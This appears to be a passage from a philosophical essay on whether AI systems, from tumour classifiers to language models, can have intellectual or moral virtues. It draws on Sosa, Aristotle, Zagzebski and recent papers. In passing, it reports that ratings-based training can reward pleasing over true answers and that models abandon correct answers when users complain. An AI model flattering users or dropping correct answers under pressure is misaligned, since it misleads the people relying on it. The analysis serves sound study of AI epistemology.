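A well-known case shows why the difference matters. Barney looks at a real barn and believes it is a barn, without knowing that nearly every other "barn" in the area is a painted front. Sosa holds that Barney has animal knowledge, because his eyesight showed him a barn, but lacks reflective knowledge, because he couldn't tell whether he was in a place where his eyesight could be trusted. Duncan Pritchard finds it obvious that Barney doesn't know at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in which non-philosophers overwhelmingly said that people in such cases do know. A classifier would be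 in Barney's position if it correctly labelled the one genuine scan in a batch of convincing fakes.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies both kinds of knowledge to machines. In one of Devitt's examples, a drone that drops fire retardant performs aptly if it hits the fire because of sophisticated programming and thorough testing. Devitt thinks artificial neural networks already have sophisticated representations, but is less sure that they help explain reflective knowledge.

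A simple classifier would have animal knowledge at most. Ohlhorst says that a system like IBM's Watson, trained on certain kinds of medical images, may give an arbitrary output if given black-and-white photographs of the Teletubbies. It is not sensitive to its own limits. A system that first checked whether an image showed human tissue, and gave no diagnosis if it didn't, would have at least a crude version of the second competence. Sosa treats suspending judgement as a performance that can show competence.

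Sosa's early definition of reflective knowledge requires an understanding of how the belief came about. Carter and McKenna take this understanding to be more animal knowledge, about the belief and its source. On that reading, it need not involve conscious insight, and a machine with apt beliefs about its own reliability could have full reflective knowledge. However, Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, aligns reflective knowledge with free epistemic agency and animal knowledge with unfree agency, and few people would call a classifier free. The case for ascribing animal knowledge to machines is therefore much stronger than the case for ascribing reflective knowledge.

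### The thermometer

A good kitchen thermometer is right thousands of times a year, but nobody thinks it knows that the kitchen is warm. Yet its readings seem to pass Sosa's test, since they have an aim and are right because the thermometer is well made. If a thermometer can pass, then passing is only weak evidence that a classifier knows anything.

A reliabilist can answer that knowledge is apt belief and that a thermometer has no beliefs. Devitt also points to a difference in complexity, because a cognitive agent has many subsystems and its overall reliability depends on theirs. A dog that smells smoke may bark, wake the family and stay out of the kitchen for a week, whereas a thermometer's reading has no further effect within the thermometer.

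This reply works better for versatile systems than for narrow ones, even though the reliability of narrow systems is easier to measure and sum up. A classifier that only produces one label is more like the thermometer than the dog. A general-purpose model is less like the thermometer, because it can use the diagnosis to compare treatments, predict side effects and draft a letter to the patient.

### Mr Truetemp

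The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a case about a person, so there is no question that the subject can have beliefs. A surgeon implants a device in the head of a man called Mr Truetemp without telling him. The device registers the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and he is right, but he has no idea why he thinks so and never checks. Lehrer holds that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, however reliable he is.

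AI systems resemble Truetemp in that people gave them their abilities, and they may be unaware of how those abilities work. Sosa's distinction allows a compromise where Truetemp has animal knowledge of the temperature but not reflective knowledge, though many people will find even this too generous.

John Greco's version of reliabilism suggests a different reply. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Greco requires the agent herself to be reliable because of how she is disposed to form beliefs. A device that works without Truetemp's knowledge doesn't seem to be part of how he thinks, so its reliability may not count as his. A trained classifier does better in one respect, since its ability wasn't added to an existing mind. But it has no wider intellectual character for the ability to belong to.

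Part of what seems wrong with Truetemp may be that he could easily check a thermometer but doesn't. The classifier can't be blamed for that, because it has no way of checking. An internalist will answer that a believer who can't look for reasons is no better off than one who neglects to, since neither has any reason to trust the result. This seems right if the question is whether the believer has good reasons, but Sosa's account of animal knowledge doesn't require them.

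The Truetemp case is also stronger evidence against ascribing knowledge than against ascribing virtue. Someone can deny that Truetemp knows the temperature and still grant that he is now very good at getting it right. Reliabilists who define knowledge as true belief that comes from virtue can't say this as easily, because they would have to explain why his new ability isn't a virtue or isn't his own.

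### Whether there is a belief to be true

Sosa's definition of knowledge requires belief, and it is controversial whether any machine has beliefs. Devitt takes a functional view, on which people and technologies can be said to believe something when they act as though it were true. It is hard to decide how much of this behavior is enough for belief.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives two standards for when a language model believes a statement. By the weaker standard, the model believes it if its confidence in the statement is high relative to the alternatives. The stronger standard also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses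 do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by the stronger standard the model didn't believe that they are.

The stronger standard seems too strong for people as well. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Many adults would say that mammals don't lay eggs, though most would add that the platypus is an exception if reminded of it. It would be fairer to test whether a model makes the same correction. Fierro and colleagues also describe a more practical standard that requires only probable correctness on relevant matters, and they conclude that Llama-3 knows by that standard that platypuses are mammals.

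Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and about a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists were almost evenly split (31% no, 34% yes). A definition of knowledge in terms of intellectual virtue was popular with both groups. But their version of it, which follows Linda Zagzebski, requires the belief to be motivated only by truthfulness, so its popularity doesn't support reliabilism.

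Another question is what a model's internal states are about. A belief that grapefruits are sour has to be about grapefruits, not just the word "grapefruit". *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) examines which of the two a language model's activity represents. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that many models have learned only from text, so it is natural to worry that they represent only words. Williams examines whether a model could represent the world through an internal structure that corresponds to it, somewhat as a map does. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon report a more confident view from Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, who argue that what language models represent doesn't depend only on how people interpret them. The worry applies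 less to a tumour classifier because it learns from images of tumours.

If machines have no beliefs, a reliabilist can still assess their outputs. A classifier's label "malignant" is true or false whether or not the classifier believes it. Intellectual virtues include being good at sharing truth, and a system without beliefs might share a great deal of it. But a good encyclopedia also shares truth, and people don't usually say that a book has intellectual virtues. A classifier without beliefs would likewise be a good source rather than a good thinker.

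### What a language model aims at

A shot is not apt if it hits a target the archer wasn't aiming at. A similar problem arises if a language model aims at plausible text. Asked for the capital of Australia, such a model may correctly answer "Canberra", but the answer would come from competence in continuing sentences.

Ohlhorst argued that the goal of the early chatbots was to reproduce the patterns of language in their training data. If they were often right, it was because true sentences tend to be plausible and much of the training text was accurate. They also weren't sensitive to their own mistakes. Ohlhorst rated Watson higher because its goal was a correct diagnosis, but held that it couldn't be an autonomous epistemic agent because it wasn't sensitive to its own limits. Carter drew a similar line in 2023, writing that ChatGPT was optimised for conversational fluency even where this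 conflicted with accuracy.

These verdicts were reasonable at the time, but training has changed. Developers now also train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. A wrong answer gets no reward, however well written it is. Many models can also search for sources or run a calculation before they reply. Ohlhorst discussed an early example, a plugin that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia, and called it a kind of habit. A talent for plausible prose can't explain the machine-checked proofs described earlier.

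Plausibility is still an aim. Models begin by learning to predict text, and developers then train them on people's ratings, which can reward a pleasing answer over a true one. Current models are probably best described as having several aims, with truth most clearly among them in fields where somebody can check the answers. A model's correct proof of a theorem is therefore a good candidate for an apt performance, and a much better one than its confident account of why a marriage failed, even if that account happens to be right.

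Sosa's scheme requires only that a thing have an aim, even if, like a heart, it didn't choose that aim. So the scheme isn't affected by Marchal and colleagues' point that AI agents pursue accuracy mainly to satisfy an outside demand. But someone still has to explain how a machine comes to have an aim.

### Functions and trustworthy AI

Many philosophers hold that a trustworthy person needs goodwill or good character. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) say they think this is too human-centred to apply to AI. They instead define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they hold that a machine's obligations come from its functions. Their subject is trust, but what they say about functions can also be applied to virtue.

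A function can come from design or from history. A knife has the function of cutting because its designer intended it to cut. It also has that function because earlier knives cut well, which is part of why people still make knives. Philosophers call the historical kind of function etiological. Hearts have only this kind, since pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and so helps explain why hearts still exist.

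The two kinds can conflict. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design makes it crash whenever it encounters a common, simple tumour. The system works as designed, but no one should trust it. Their explanation is that such systems exist because they recognise tumours, and this history takes priority over design when the two conflict.

This suggests an answer to the problem about language models. If people keep using a chatbot partly because its answers are true, then giving true answers becomes one of its functions, even if its designers cared only about fluency. Simion and Kelp say, similarly, that the human practice of telling people things has survived because it gives hearers knowledge, so someone who tells others what she doesn't know is doing it badly. But if people keep using a chatbot because it flatters them, flattery becomes one of its functions too.

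Carter raises this kind of difficulty. Recognising tumours is a representational function, because success consists in representing something accurately, but many AI systems have other functions. The function of Google DeepMind's AlphaCode was to write useful code, and that of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching. Researchers have found that the recommender promotes conspiracy theories. If performing any function well makes a system trustworthy, the recommender is trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching. If only representational functions count, AlphaCode is no more trustworthy than the recommender, which seems to underrate AlphaCode.

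In Ohlhorst's summary, Carter and Rune Nyrup both object that such functions are narrow and don't add up to general trustworthiness. Nyrup is mainly concerned about systems that perform their functions well at the expense of the people who trust them. He proposes basing a system's obligations on the norms that ought to govern the social practice it takes part in. A diagnostic system would then have some of a doctor's obligations.

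Replying in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who can be relied on to carry out the boss's orders however terrible they are. They reject Nyrup's proposal because machines have replaced people in factories too, and it seems odd to say that a bottling machine is subject to moral norms.

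The reply is consistent, but it means accepting that fulfilling a function is a narrow kind of success. This is a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust an AI system in general, but less of one for the argument about virtue, because Sosa also ties each competence to a field. Whether a system's competence is an intellectual virtue depends on the system's function. The recommender may be very competent, but its competence isn't an intellectual virtue, because its function is to increase viewing rather than to arrive at truth. The tumour classifier's function is to get things right.

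History may not be essential either. Ohlhorst imagines an AI system that would be excellent at classifying minerals, although nobody ever thinks to use it for that. Neither its design nor its history gives it this function, but he would still credit it with an epistemic virtue because of what it can do. This is a natural thing to say about an ability, but it brings back the question of aim, since almost any complicated system would be good at something no one has thought of.

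### Skill and virtue

Suppose a classifier passes all these tests. Its labels are true because of its own competence, and reaching the truth is its function. A critic can still say that this makes it skilled but not virtuous.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes skill from virtue by comparing deliberate mistakes with accidental ones. In a craft, he says, a person who errs on purpose is better than one who errs by accident, but with practical wisdom and the virtues that person is worse. A teacher who misspells a word on the board for her pupils to correct shows that she can spell. A man who betrays a friend on purpose is more disloyal than if he had done it by accident. A skill is an ability that its owner may use well, badly or not at all, whereas a virtue includes a disposition to use an ability well. Practical wisdom is an intellectual virtue, so Aristotle's contrast isn't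 limited to moral virtues.

Suppose a dishonest insurer reverses the classifier's labels, so that the classifier reports every dangerous tumour as harmless. It still distinguishes the two kinds as well as before, and nothing in it resists the change. An honest doctor with the same diagnostic skill would refuse to sign the reports. The critic will say that the classifier has the doctor's skill but lacks whatever makes her refuse.

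Ohlhorst, who is sympathetic to artificial virtues, says those of existing systems are more like the virtues of a knife than those of a knight. They hold only in certain contexts, they serve particular purposes, and the systems can't develop them on their own. The first point is weaker now that one model can do many kinds of work.

One of Ohlhorst's examples is even less favourable to machines than the comparison with a knife. The image generator Midjourney reliably made attractive pictures but seemed unable to make an ugly one, though users tried for fun to get one. By Aristotle's test, Midjourney lacked even a painter's skill, because a good painter can paint badly when she wants to.

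Reliabilists can reply that the critic uses "virtue" too narrowly. The Greek word for virtue, *aretē*, means excellence, and Aristotle speaks of the excellence of an eye or a horse. He also lists craft among the states by which the soul reaches truth, although scholars disagree about whether he thought it a virtue in its own right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reliabilists claim Aristotle for their side because he seems to have thought of the intellectual virtues more as powers of reaching truth than as character traits.

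They can also question whether the test applies to faculties. A woman with good eyesight can say that a red wall is green, but she can't deliberately see it as green or make herself believe that it is. People can err deliberately in what they say and do, but hardly at all in what they perceive or remember. So even if good eyesight fails the test for a virtue, it isn't much like a skill either. This defence works less well for machines, because testers judge them by their outputs, and an output, like a statement, can be false by design.

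The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems right to concede that, unlike fair-mindedness and intellectual courage, good vision and memory don't make someone a better person, even in an intellectual sense. Vision and memory are still intellectual excellences, and Sosa's account also includes traits like curiosity, as aids to the faculties that reach the truth.

If "virtue" covers any reliable ability to reach the truth, a good classifier can have an intellectual virtue without awareness or motive. But this broad definition makes it less surprising that epistemic virtues are easier to ascribe to AI than moral ones, because people's abilities are also easier to establish than their good character. An employer can test a bookkeeper's arithmetic in an afternoon but may need years to find out whether he is honest.

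## Whether feeling separates moral from intellectual virtue

An employer who wonders whether her bookkeeper is honest may want to know how he would feel about cheating her, but she has no such interest in how he feels about long division. Premises 3 and 4 generalize this contrast. They state that moral virtue requires right feeling, while intellectual virtue does not, because reliability at reaching truth requires no feeling. This rule derives from Aristotle, although his own account includes an intellectual virtue that requires right feeling.

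### Aristotle's division of the virtues

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle sorts virtues by the part of the soul they perfect. One part reasons, and another desires and feels but can obey reason. His evidence for the two parts is inner conflict, as when a man judges that he has eaten enough cake but still wants another slice. Intellectual virtues such as philosophic wisdom belong to the reasoning part, and moral virtues such as temperance and generosity to the part that desires and feels.

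Aristotle treats pleasure and pain as signs of character. A man who refuses cake is temperate if he does so gladly, but not if he resents it. Aristotle also rejects the idea that virtue is a calm state with little feeling. On his view, a virtuous person feels anger, fear and pity at the right times and towards the right people, so a machine that felt nothing would lack moral virtue however well it behaved. By contrast, he says in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the good state of thinking in pure inquiry is truth and the bad state is falsity, which is close to premise 3.

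He also explains how someone can do a just act without being just. Suppose two neighbours each find a wallet on the stairs and return it with the money inside. One returns it only because he noticed the camera above the door. The other acts as a just person does if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character, so that she would do the same next month on a dark street.

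Aristotle says that a craft requires only the first of these, knowledge. A writer can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or at someone's prompting, but it shows that she knows grammar only if it came from her own knowledge. This closely resembles Sosa's requirement that a performance succeed because of the performer's competence.

Two of Aristotle's conditions involve feeling, though he doesn't list it separately. He defines choice as deliberate desire, and a firm character includes settled ways of feeling. People also expect knowledge and a stable character of a careful scientist, so if moral virtue is harder for a machine than intellectual virtue, the extra difficulty has to come from desire and feeling.

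### Felt and functional emotions

When a woman is afraid of a dog, she has an unpleasant experience. Her fear also fixes her attention on the dog, makes her cross the street, and leads her to take another route the next day. A felt emotion includes the experience. A functional emotion is a state that has the same effects, whether or not any experience comes with it. Functionalists think that a state that did everything fear does would be fear, while their critics think it could lack the experience, which they consider the most important part of fear.

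The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier are evidence of something like functional emotions, but not of felt ones. Whether premise 4 rules out current machines therefore depends on whether moral virtue requires felt emotions or only functional ones.

Aristotle seems to mean felt emotion, since he describes anger, fear and pity as feelings accompanied by pleasure or pain. But he cares about pleasure and pain partly because, he says, people do bad things for pleasure and avoid noble ones because of pain. A functional state could influence action in the same way.

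### Behaving virtuously without being virtuous

In a 2022 article that Tabaczek discusses, Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argue that AI systems can behave virtuously but can't be virtuous, at least with present or foreseeable technology. They focus mainly on social robots, such as companions for lonely people. On their Aristotelian account, a virtuous agent performs the right actions, with the right feelings, in the right way.

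They begin with action and imagine a child being pushed out of the way of an oncoming car by a person, by a stone that happens to roll down a hillside, or by a robot. They think a robot that has a general goal of protecting children and has to work out what to do acts more like the person than the stone. They also grant that machines may already meet Aristotle's conditions of knowledge and choice, or may soon. But they don't think a machine can have a firm character, because character concerns a whole life and not a series of outputs.

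Intellectual character traits must meet the same condition. One careful footnote doesn't make someone a careful historian. The condition for a good memory is weaker, since a person can be excellent at remembering faces all their life and bad at everything else.

Constantinescu and Crisp discuss the condition of right feeling in a few lines. They say that AI so far has no feelings of any kind, so it obviously fails the condition. But they expect defenders of moral machines to call the condition too human-centred, so they set it aside and intend most of their case to rest on the others.

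Acting in the right way includes acting for the right reasons. Some philosophers say that a machine can't act for reasons because it only follows the rules in its program. Constantinescu and Crisp find this too simple, since neural networks do things that nobody predicted. They object instead that a virtuous person's reasons have become part of who she is, while a machine calculates what to do from its training data. A virtuous person's inclinations also agree with what she does, and she enjoys acting well, whereas a merely self-controlled person does the right thing against her inclinations.

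People also need the right reasons for their beliefs. A detective who suspects the right man because she dislikes his accent has a true belief but shows no intellectual virtue. A reliabilist can explain this without mentioning feeling, because her competence doesn't explain why she is right. The further demand for harmony and enjoyment makes feeling relevant again. Constantinescu and Crisp say they mean a difference in experience, not a difference between neurons and circuits, so a functional emotion would not satisfy them.

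Acting in the right way also means responding to the circumstances, which takes practical wisdom. They think a machine could have at most an apparent, functional version of it, partly because there is no fixed body of ethical truths to train on and partly because practical wisdom draws on a person's own life history. Inquiry also requires this kind of judgment. A historian has to decide when to trust a source and when she has checked enough, and she can't settle either question by following fixed rules.

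AI systems have learned to handle far more kinds of situation since 2022, but better behaviour alone doesn't answer an objection about what lies behind it. Still, the objection supports premise 4 less than it seems to, because intellectual virtues such as thoroughness and open-mindedness also require a stable character, good reasons and a sense of the circumstances. Only feeling could then distinguish moral from intellectual virtue, and some philosophers deny that it does.

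### Zagzebski's objection

Linda Zagzebski rejects the traditional division in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996). She argues that an intellectual virtue differs from some moral virtues no more than one moral virtue differs from another, and that intellectual virtues are best understood as a kind of moral virtue.

She doesn't think inner conflict shows that the soul has separate parts, as Aristotle claims. A woman's desire to sleep can conflict with her desire to finish a novel, but nobody concludes that the two desires belong to different parts of her soul. Pleasure and pain don't separate moral from intellectual virtue either, since confusion can be painful and seeing a hypothesis confirmed can be delightful. Aristotle himself says that the pleasures of thought are superior to others.

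Zagzebski rejects the view that moral virtues manage feelings while intellectual virtues direct thinking. Temperance and courage do manage strong feelings, but justice, honesty and trustworthiness have little to do with feeling. Intellectual virtues also manage feelings, since an inquirer may badly want a belief to be true, cling to an old opinion, or dread seeing her published work refuted. And moral virtues require good thinking. A person who regularly makes others suffer isn't compassionate, whatever he intends, and a teacher whose marking clearly favours boys isn't fair, even if she believes she is.

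Aristotle also says that intellectual virtues come mainly from teaching and moral virtues from habit. Zagzebski thinks this is closer to the difference between skills and virtues. A teacher can explain the rules of logic in a term, but people learn open-mindedness as they learn courage, by imitating those who have it and practising. Both have a stage of weakness before a person fully acquires the virtue. For example, a man may know that he has no good reason to believe his horoscope and still find himself believing it.

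One objection is that people often have one kind of virtue without the other, since a scrupulous scientist can be cruel to her family. Zagzebski points out that a kind man can also be a coward, and nobody concludes from this that kindness and courage are different in nature. It would be interesting if intellectual and moral virtues occurred separately much more often than different moral virtues do, but she knows of no evidence that they do.

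Dumler-Winckler, in *Distinguishing Intellectual and Moral Virtues in the Practices of Modern Science*, uses Aquinas to defend the traditional distinction and holds that Zagzebski collapses one kind of virtue into the other. Baehr (2023) holds that intellectual character is not entirely separable from moral character but is separable enough to be worth distinguishing. That is enough to make comparing the two kinds meaningful, but it doesn't show that feeling separates them, because they could differ in other ways.

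Zagzebski's examples are about people, however, and a machine might have no feelings to manage. If a system has no pride in its earlier answers, it can give them up without a struggle. One could say that it has an unusually pure form of intellectual honesty, or that it doesn't need the virtue. The same question arises about courage in a robot that can't be afraid, so this doesn't restore the difference between moral and intellectual virtue. Current language models also have tendencies that intellectual courage would correct, such as abandoning a correct answer because a user complains, whether or not they feel any pressure.

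Zagzebski regards motives as emotions, which suggests that a machine needs felt emotions to have any virtue at all. The philosopher William Alston objected that emotion contributes nothing to her theory of knowledge. In *Responses* (2000), Zagzebski grants that the theory's formal structure doesn't require motives to be emotions, though she still expects emotion to prove critical to how people think. She adds that her theory concerns human knowledge and that other intelligent species might have different virtues. So her rejection of the old division between moral and intellectual virtue doesn't by itself exclude machines without felt emotions. But it does mean that anyone who requires feeling for kindness should explain why they require less of it for open-mindedness.

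### Curiosity, doubt and wonder

Some feelings seem to be part of inquiry itself. Philosophers call them epistemic emotions, and Zagzebski describes curiosity, doubt, wonder and awe as mixtures of thought and feeling. Curiosity leads someone to take up a question, doubt leads her to check an answer, and wonder can keep her working on a problem for years. If these states guide inquiry, a thinker without them would lack something that helps people inquire.

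Curiosity and doubt can also hinder the search for truth. Augustine and Aquinas counted curiosity as a vice, though most people now think well of it. Zagzebski borrows from the psychologist William James the case of people with a questioning mania, who can't settle on any idea and need it confirmed and explained again and again. In the opposite condition, the mind rests too easily. A good inquirer doubts to the right degree, so she knows when to start investigating, when to continue and when to stop. This closely resembles Aristotle's account of courage, which lies between feeling too much fear and too little.

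Feeling also helps people decide whom to believe. According to Zagzebski, the feeling that someone is trustworthy is partly a cause of the judgement that he is and partly a reason for it. A nurse may distrust a smooth salesman before she can say what is wrong with his figures. With experience, such feelings become more reliable, and eventually she wants to trust the people she ought to trust.

These examples are good evidence that people's intellectual virtues involve emotion, but weaker evidence that a machine's would have to. A system would have a functional counterpart of doubt if it estimated how likely its answer was to be wrong, searched for more evidence when that estimate was high, and stopped when further searching was unlikely to help. If doubt matters because it guides inquiry, this counterpart may be enough.

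In human beings, the experience of doubt may itself guide inquiry, because a nagging doubt bothers people until they deal with it. It doesn't follow that only felt doubt could guide inquiry. The same reasoning applies to some moral emotions. If guilt matters because it makes people apologise and repair the damage, a functional counterpart with the same effects might be enough. Someone who accepts functional doubt but insists on felt guilt needs a further reason, such as that the victim is owed real remorse. That reason is plausible, and because a misread document isn't owed anything, inquiry seems to have no close parallel.

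### Practical wisdom

Aristotle counts practical wisdom as an intellectual virtue, but he thinks it is impossible without moral virtue. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that practical wisdom concerns living well in general, not just one part of life such as health, and that it requires knowledge of particulars. For example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome.

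Such knowledge takes experience, which is why Aristotle says young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise. If he is right, the machine-checked proofs described earlier are weak evidence that a model has practical wisdom, though they are excellent evidence of another intellectual virtue.

Aristotle thinks practical wisdom requires moral virtue, whereas cleverness does not. Cleverness is the ability to find effective means to any goal, so a swindler can be very clever. Practical wisdom needs the right goal, which Aristotle thinks only a good person sees properly, because vice distorts people's view of what is worth doing. He says that pleasure and pain spoil judgements about how to act, though not the judgement that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. Moral virtue also requires practical wisdom, since someone with kind impulses but no practical wisdom may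 do harm, like a strong man who stumbles because he can't see.

Zagzebski notes that Aristotle and Aquinas accept that nobody would reason without a desire for truth, yet they don't seem to think that desires disrupt theoretical reasoning as they disrupt practical reasoning. The triangle example favours their view, because a child measuring angles has much less to gain from a mistake than a scientist with a favourite theory does.

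Even if Aristotle is right about triangles, practical wisdom is an exception to the rule in premises 3 and 4. He says its good state is truth in agreement with right desire. Ascribing practical wisdom to a machine would therefore mean ascribing right desire too, so it can't be easier to ascribe than moral virtue in the sense of having fewer conditions to meet. Aristotle probably means felt desire, but his argument from cleverness requires only something that sets good goals and keeps the agent's attention on what matters, and a functional state might do that.

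Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, come close to reversing the usual order, in which intellectual virtues are easier to ascribe to AI than moral ones. They assume for the sake of argument that a machine without emotions could behave like a person with good moral habits. Developers might train it on a large collection of praiseworthy decisions until it also did well in new but ordinary situations. They compare this to the morality of a nice teenager. But they deny that the machine could go on to acquire practical wisdom, the more intellectual of the two achievements.

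They grant only the behaviour that goes with good character, not the character itself, so they haven't shown that a moral virtue is easier for a machine to have. But their argument shows that an intellectual virtue can be the main obstacle even when feelings aren't at issue.

Their reason is that no set of rules can settle what to do in every situation. Suppose a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then learns that a band he has wanted to hear all his life is playing a long way off. Groff and Symons say that some people would forgive him for going, while a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. A wise person can judge which consideration matters more in a particular case. Developers could train a system to respect individual patients and also to share scarce treatment fairly, but it would still need a way to rank these principles when they conflict.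 If developers used a third set of examples to teach it that, one could still ask how it should resolve conflicts involving the third.

This regress seems less serious than Groff and Symons suggest. When two principles conflict, a wise doctor looks at the patient, the shortage and the likely results, rather than consulting a higher principle and then a higher one still. A model can learn from cases that already involve both respect and fairness, without a separate set of examples to rank the two. Groff and Symons had in mind systems such as Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained on 19 rules, which couldn't settle conflicts between those rules. Current models often weigh one value against another and change their verdict when the details change. It is harder to say whether they do this wisely, for the same reasons that moral answers are hard to mark.

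Groff and Symons also argue, more fundamentally, that practical wisdom is a rational power that can't be reduced to regular patterns of response, however complicated, and that machine learning produces only such patterns. On this view, a system that merely reproduced a wise person's verdicts would still lack her wisdom. The argument depends on a controversial metaphysics of powers, and they accept that it won't settle the question for Kantians or utilitarians. The argument doesn't depend on emotion of either kind, so a machine with rich felt emotions could still fail their test.

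### Virtues unlike human ones

If machines can't have human virtues, they might have others. Tabaczek starts from a thin definition of virtue as a stable and reliable disposition that perfects one of an agent's powers. A spelling program might meet this definition if, after much use, it learned to recognise words that were never in its dictionary. It would not matter that engineers had given the program its purpose.

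Aquinas's fuller account of moral virtue requires felt emotion. He distinguishes moral virtue from emotion, since an emotion begins in appetite and moves towards reason, while moral virtue begins in reason and shapes appetite. But he also holds that moral virtue produces pleasure or sorrow as well as good actions. Tabaczek allows that "appetite" in its broad sense, an inclination towards whatever suits a thing's nature, needs no awareness and might apply to a machine. The emotions are a greater obstacle, because Aquinas thinks of them as movements of the senses in a creature that is both body and soul.

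Yet feeling matters less to Tabaczek's conclusion than one might expect. He argues mainly that human virtue belongs to the human mind, which on Aquinas's view depends on an immaterial soul. This rules out human intellectual virtues in a machine as well as moral ones. He then allows that there could be machine-based counterparts of both kinds, including knowledge, courage, justice and even prudence, the last perhaps in a system that diagnoses diseases and predicts how patients will fare. To allow the moral counterparts, he has to leave emotion aside. A reader who does the same has little reason to think the intellectual counterparts much easier to ascribe.

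Dorobantu (2024), in *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, supposes that an AI system is conscious and has about as much free will as people do. Its virtues might still be very unlike human ones, because it would have a different body, different needs and possibly a near-perfect memory. It might think so fast that people seemed as slow to it as plants seem to us. Curiosity might work differently in a creature with direct access to vast stores of knowledge, and satisfying it might not be pleasurable.

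Dorobantu thinks an AI's moral virtues would be slightly stranger than its intellectual ones, because familiar behaviour would hide unfamiliar motives. An AI might follow the feelings of thousands of people at once without ever having been hurt as they have. Dorobantu finds this sort of empathy eerie and even deceitful. He also suspects that endless patience lacks something if the AI never has to overcome an urge to hurry.

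Aristotle would disagree with him about patience. On Aristotle's view, someone who still has to fight the urge is only self-controlled, not fully virtuous. Full virtue therefore doesn't require the struggle, but it does require taking the right pleasure in waiting when waiting is best, which the system might lack.

The worry about empathy is harder to answer, and consciousness alone doesn't remove it. Moral virtue requires the right feelings, and a conscious machine might feel emotions that are nothing like sympathy. A language model with no experiences might have functional emotions much closer to ours, because it learned from what people have written about theirs. Anyone who thinks kindness has to be felt must deny that the language model is kind, even if it is far better than the conscious machine at noticing when someone is upset.

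## The reply that intellectual virtue requires caring about truth

Responsibilists hold that someone who weighs every objection carefully but doesn't care whether any of them is right lacks part of what open-mindedness requires. Similarly, many people would hesitate to call a chatbot kind if it noticed their distress but had no wish for them to feel better. If responsibilists are right, premise 1 is false for a large group of intellectual virtues, because reliability isn't enough for those virtues, however well we measure it.

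### Three accounts of the motive

Zagzebski defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" that involves a motivation to produce a certain end and reliable success in producing it. Brogaard explains in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility* that a motive in this sense is an emotion that starts an action and directs it towards an end, and that a motivation is a standing disposition to have such motives. People often don't notice their motives. For example, a proofreader may care about accuracy all day without thinking about it.

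The other parts of the definition also exclude things people might confuse with virtue. Alvarez-Abarejo (2025), in *On Virtue Epistemology and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, sets out Zagzebski's reasons. A virtue has to be acquired because nobody deserves praise for a natural gift such as sharp hearing. Unlike a skill, it also has to be used when the occasion calls for it, so someone who regularly keeps quiet when honesty requires her to speak isn't honest.

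On Zagzebski's account, the motives of all the intellectual virtues come from a motivation for knowledge or, more broadly, for "cognitive contact with reality". Someone who wants to know the truth will want to hear views that conflict with her own, which is the motive of open-mindedness. She will also want to examine the evidence on both sides, which is the motive of thoroughness. Moral virtues have the same structure but aim at moral ends, such as relieving suffering. A machine without the motivation for knowledge would therefore lack all the intellectual virtues.

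Montmarquet also starts from a desire for truth, and describes the other intellectual virtues as qualities that a person with this desire would want. But he doesn't require these qualities to lead to the truth. Suppose a demon has arranged the world so that careful people usually reach false conclusions and careless people reach true ones. A careful woman in that world lacks the virtue by Zagzebski's definition, since she isn't reliable. Montmarquet would say she has it, because anyone who wanted the truth and saw the world as she does would want to be careful.

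Baehr holds that a trait is an intellectual virtue if it involves a positive orientation towards epistemic goods, such as truth, knowledge and understanding, and adds to someone's personal worth for that reason. Personal worth is how good someone is as a person, as distinct from how talented or useful she is. A quiz champion with a perfect memory may be more impressive than a slow reader who badly wants to understand the French Revolution, but only the reader's desire to understand makes her a better person in Baehr's sense.

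Baehr doesn't claim that all knowledge depends on intellectual virtues. Sylvan, in *Responsibilism within Reason*, classifies him as a "weak" responsibilist, who gives them only a supporting role in the theory of knowledge. So Baehr could allow that a machine knows a great deal and still deny that it has any. A long record of true answers would meet one of Zagzebski's conditions for virtue, but for Montmarquet and Baehr it would matter only as evidence of what the machine was trying to do.

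### Two inquirers with the same answer

Suppose a county wants to know whether closing a village school would save money, and two officials, Ruth and Martin, look into it separately. Each reads the treasurer's case for closing it and the parents' case against, and questions both sides by phone. Each concludes, correctly, that the cost of extra buses would cancel the savings. Ruth did this because she wanted to know the answer. Martin doesn't care about the answer and did it to win the approval of their manager, who admires balanced reports.

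Mueller (2025), in *Rethinking Epistemic Responsibilist Virtue*, discusses a similar pair of cases. A speaker at a public event argues for cutting welfare programmes, and a listener who disagrees hears him out and asks him to explain. She acts open-mindedly if she wants to understand his reasoning, whereas if she is only afraid to interrupt, she acts rightly but not virtuously. Mueller requires a desire for truth to be the main reason for the act, so Martin would fail even if he were slightly curious about the buses.

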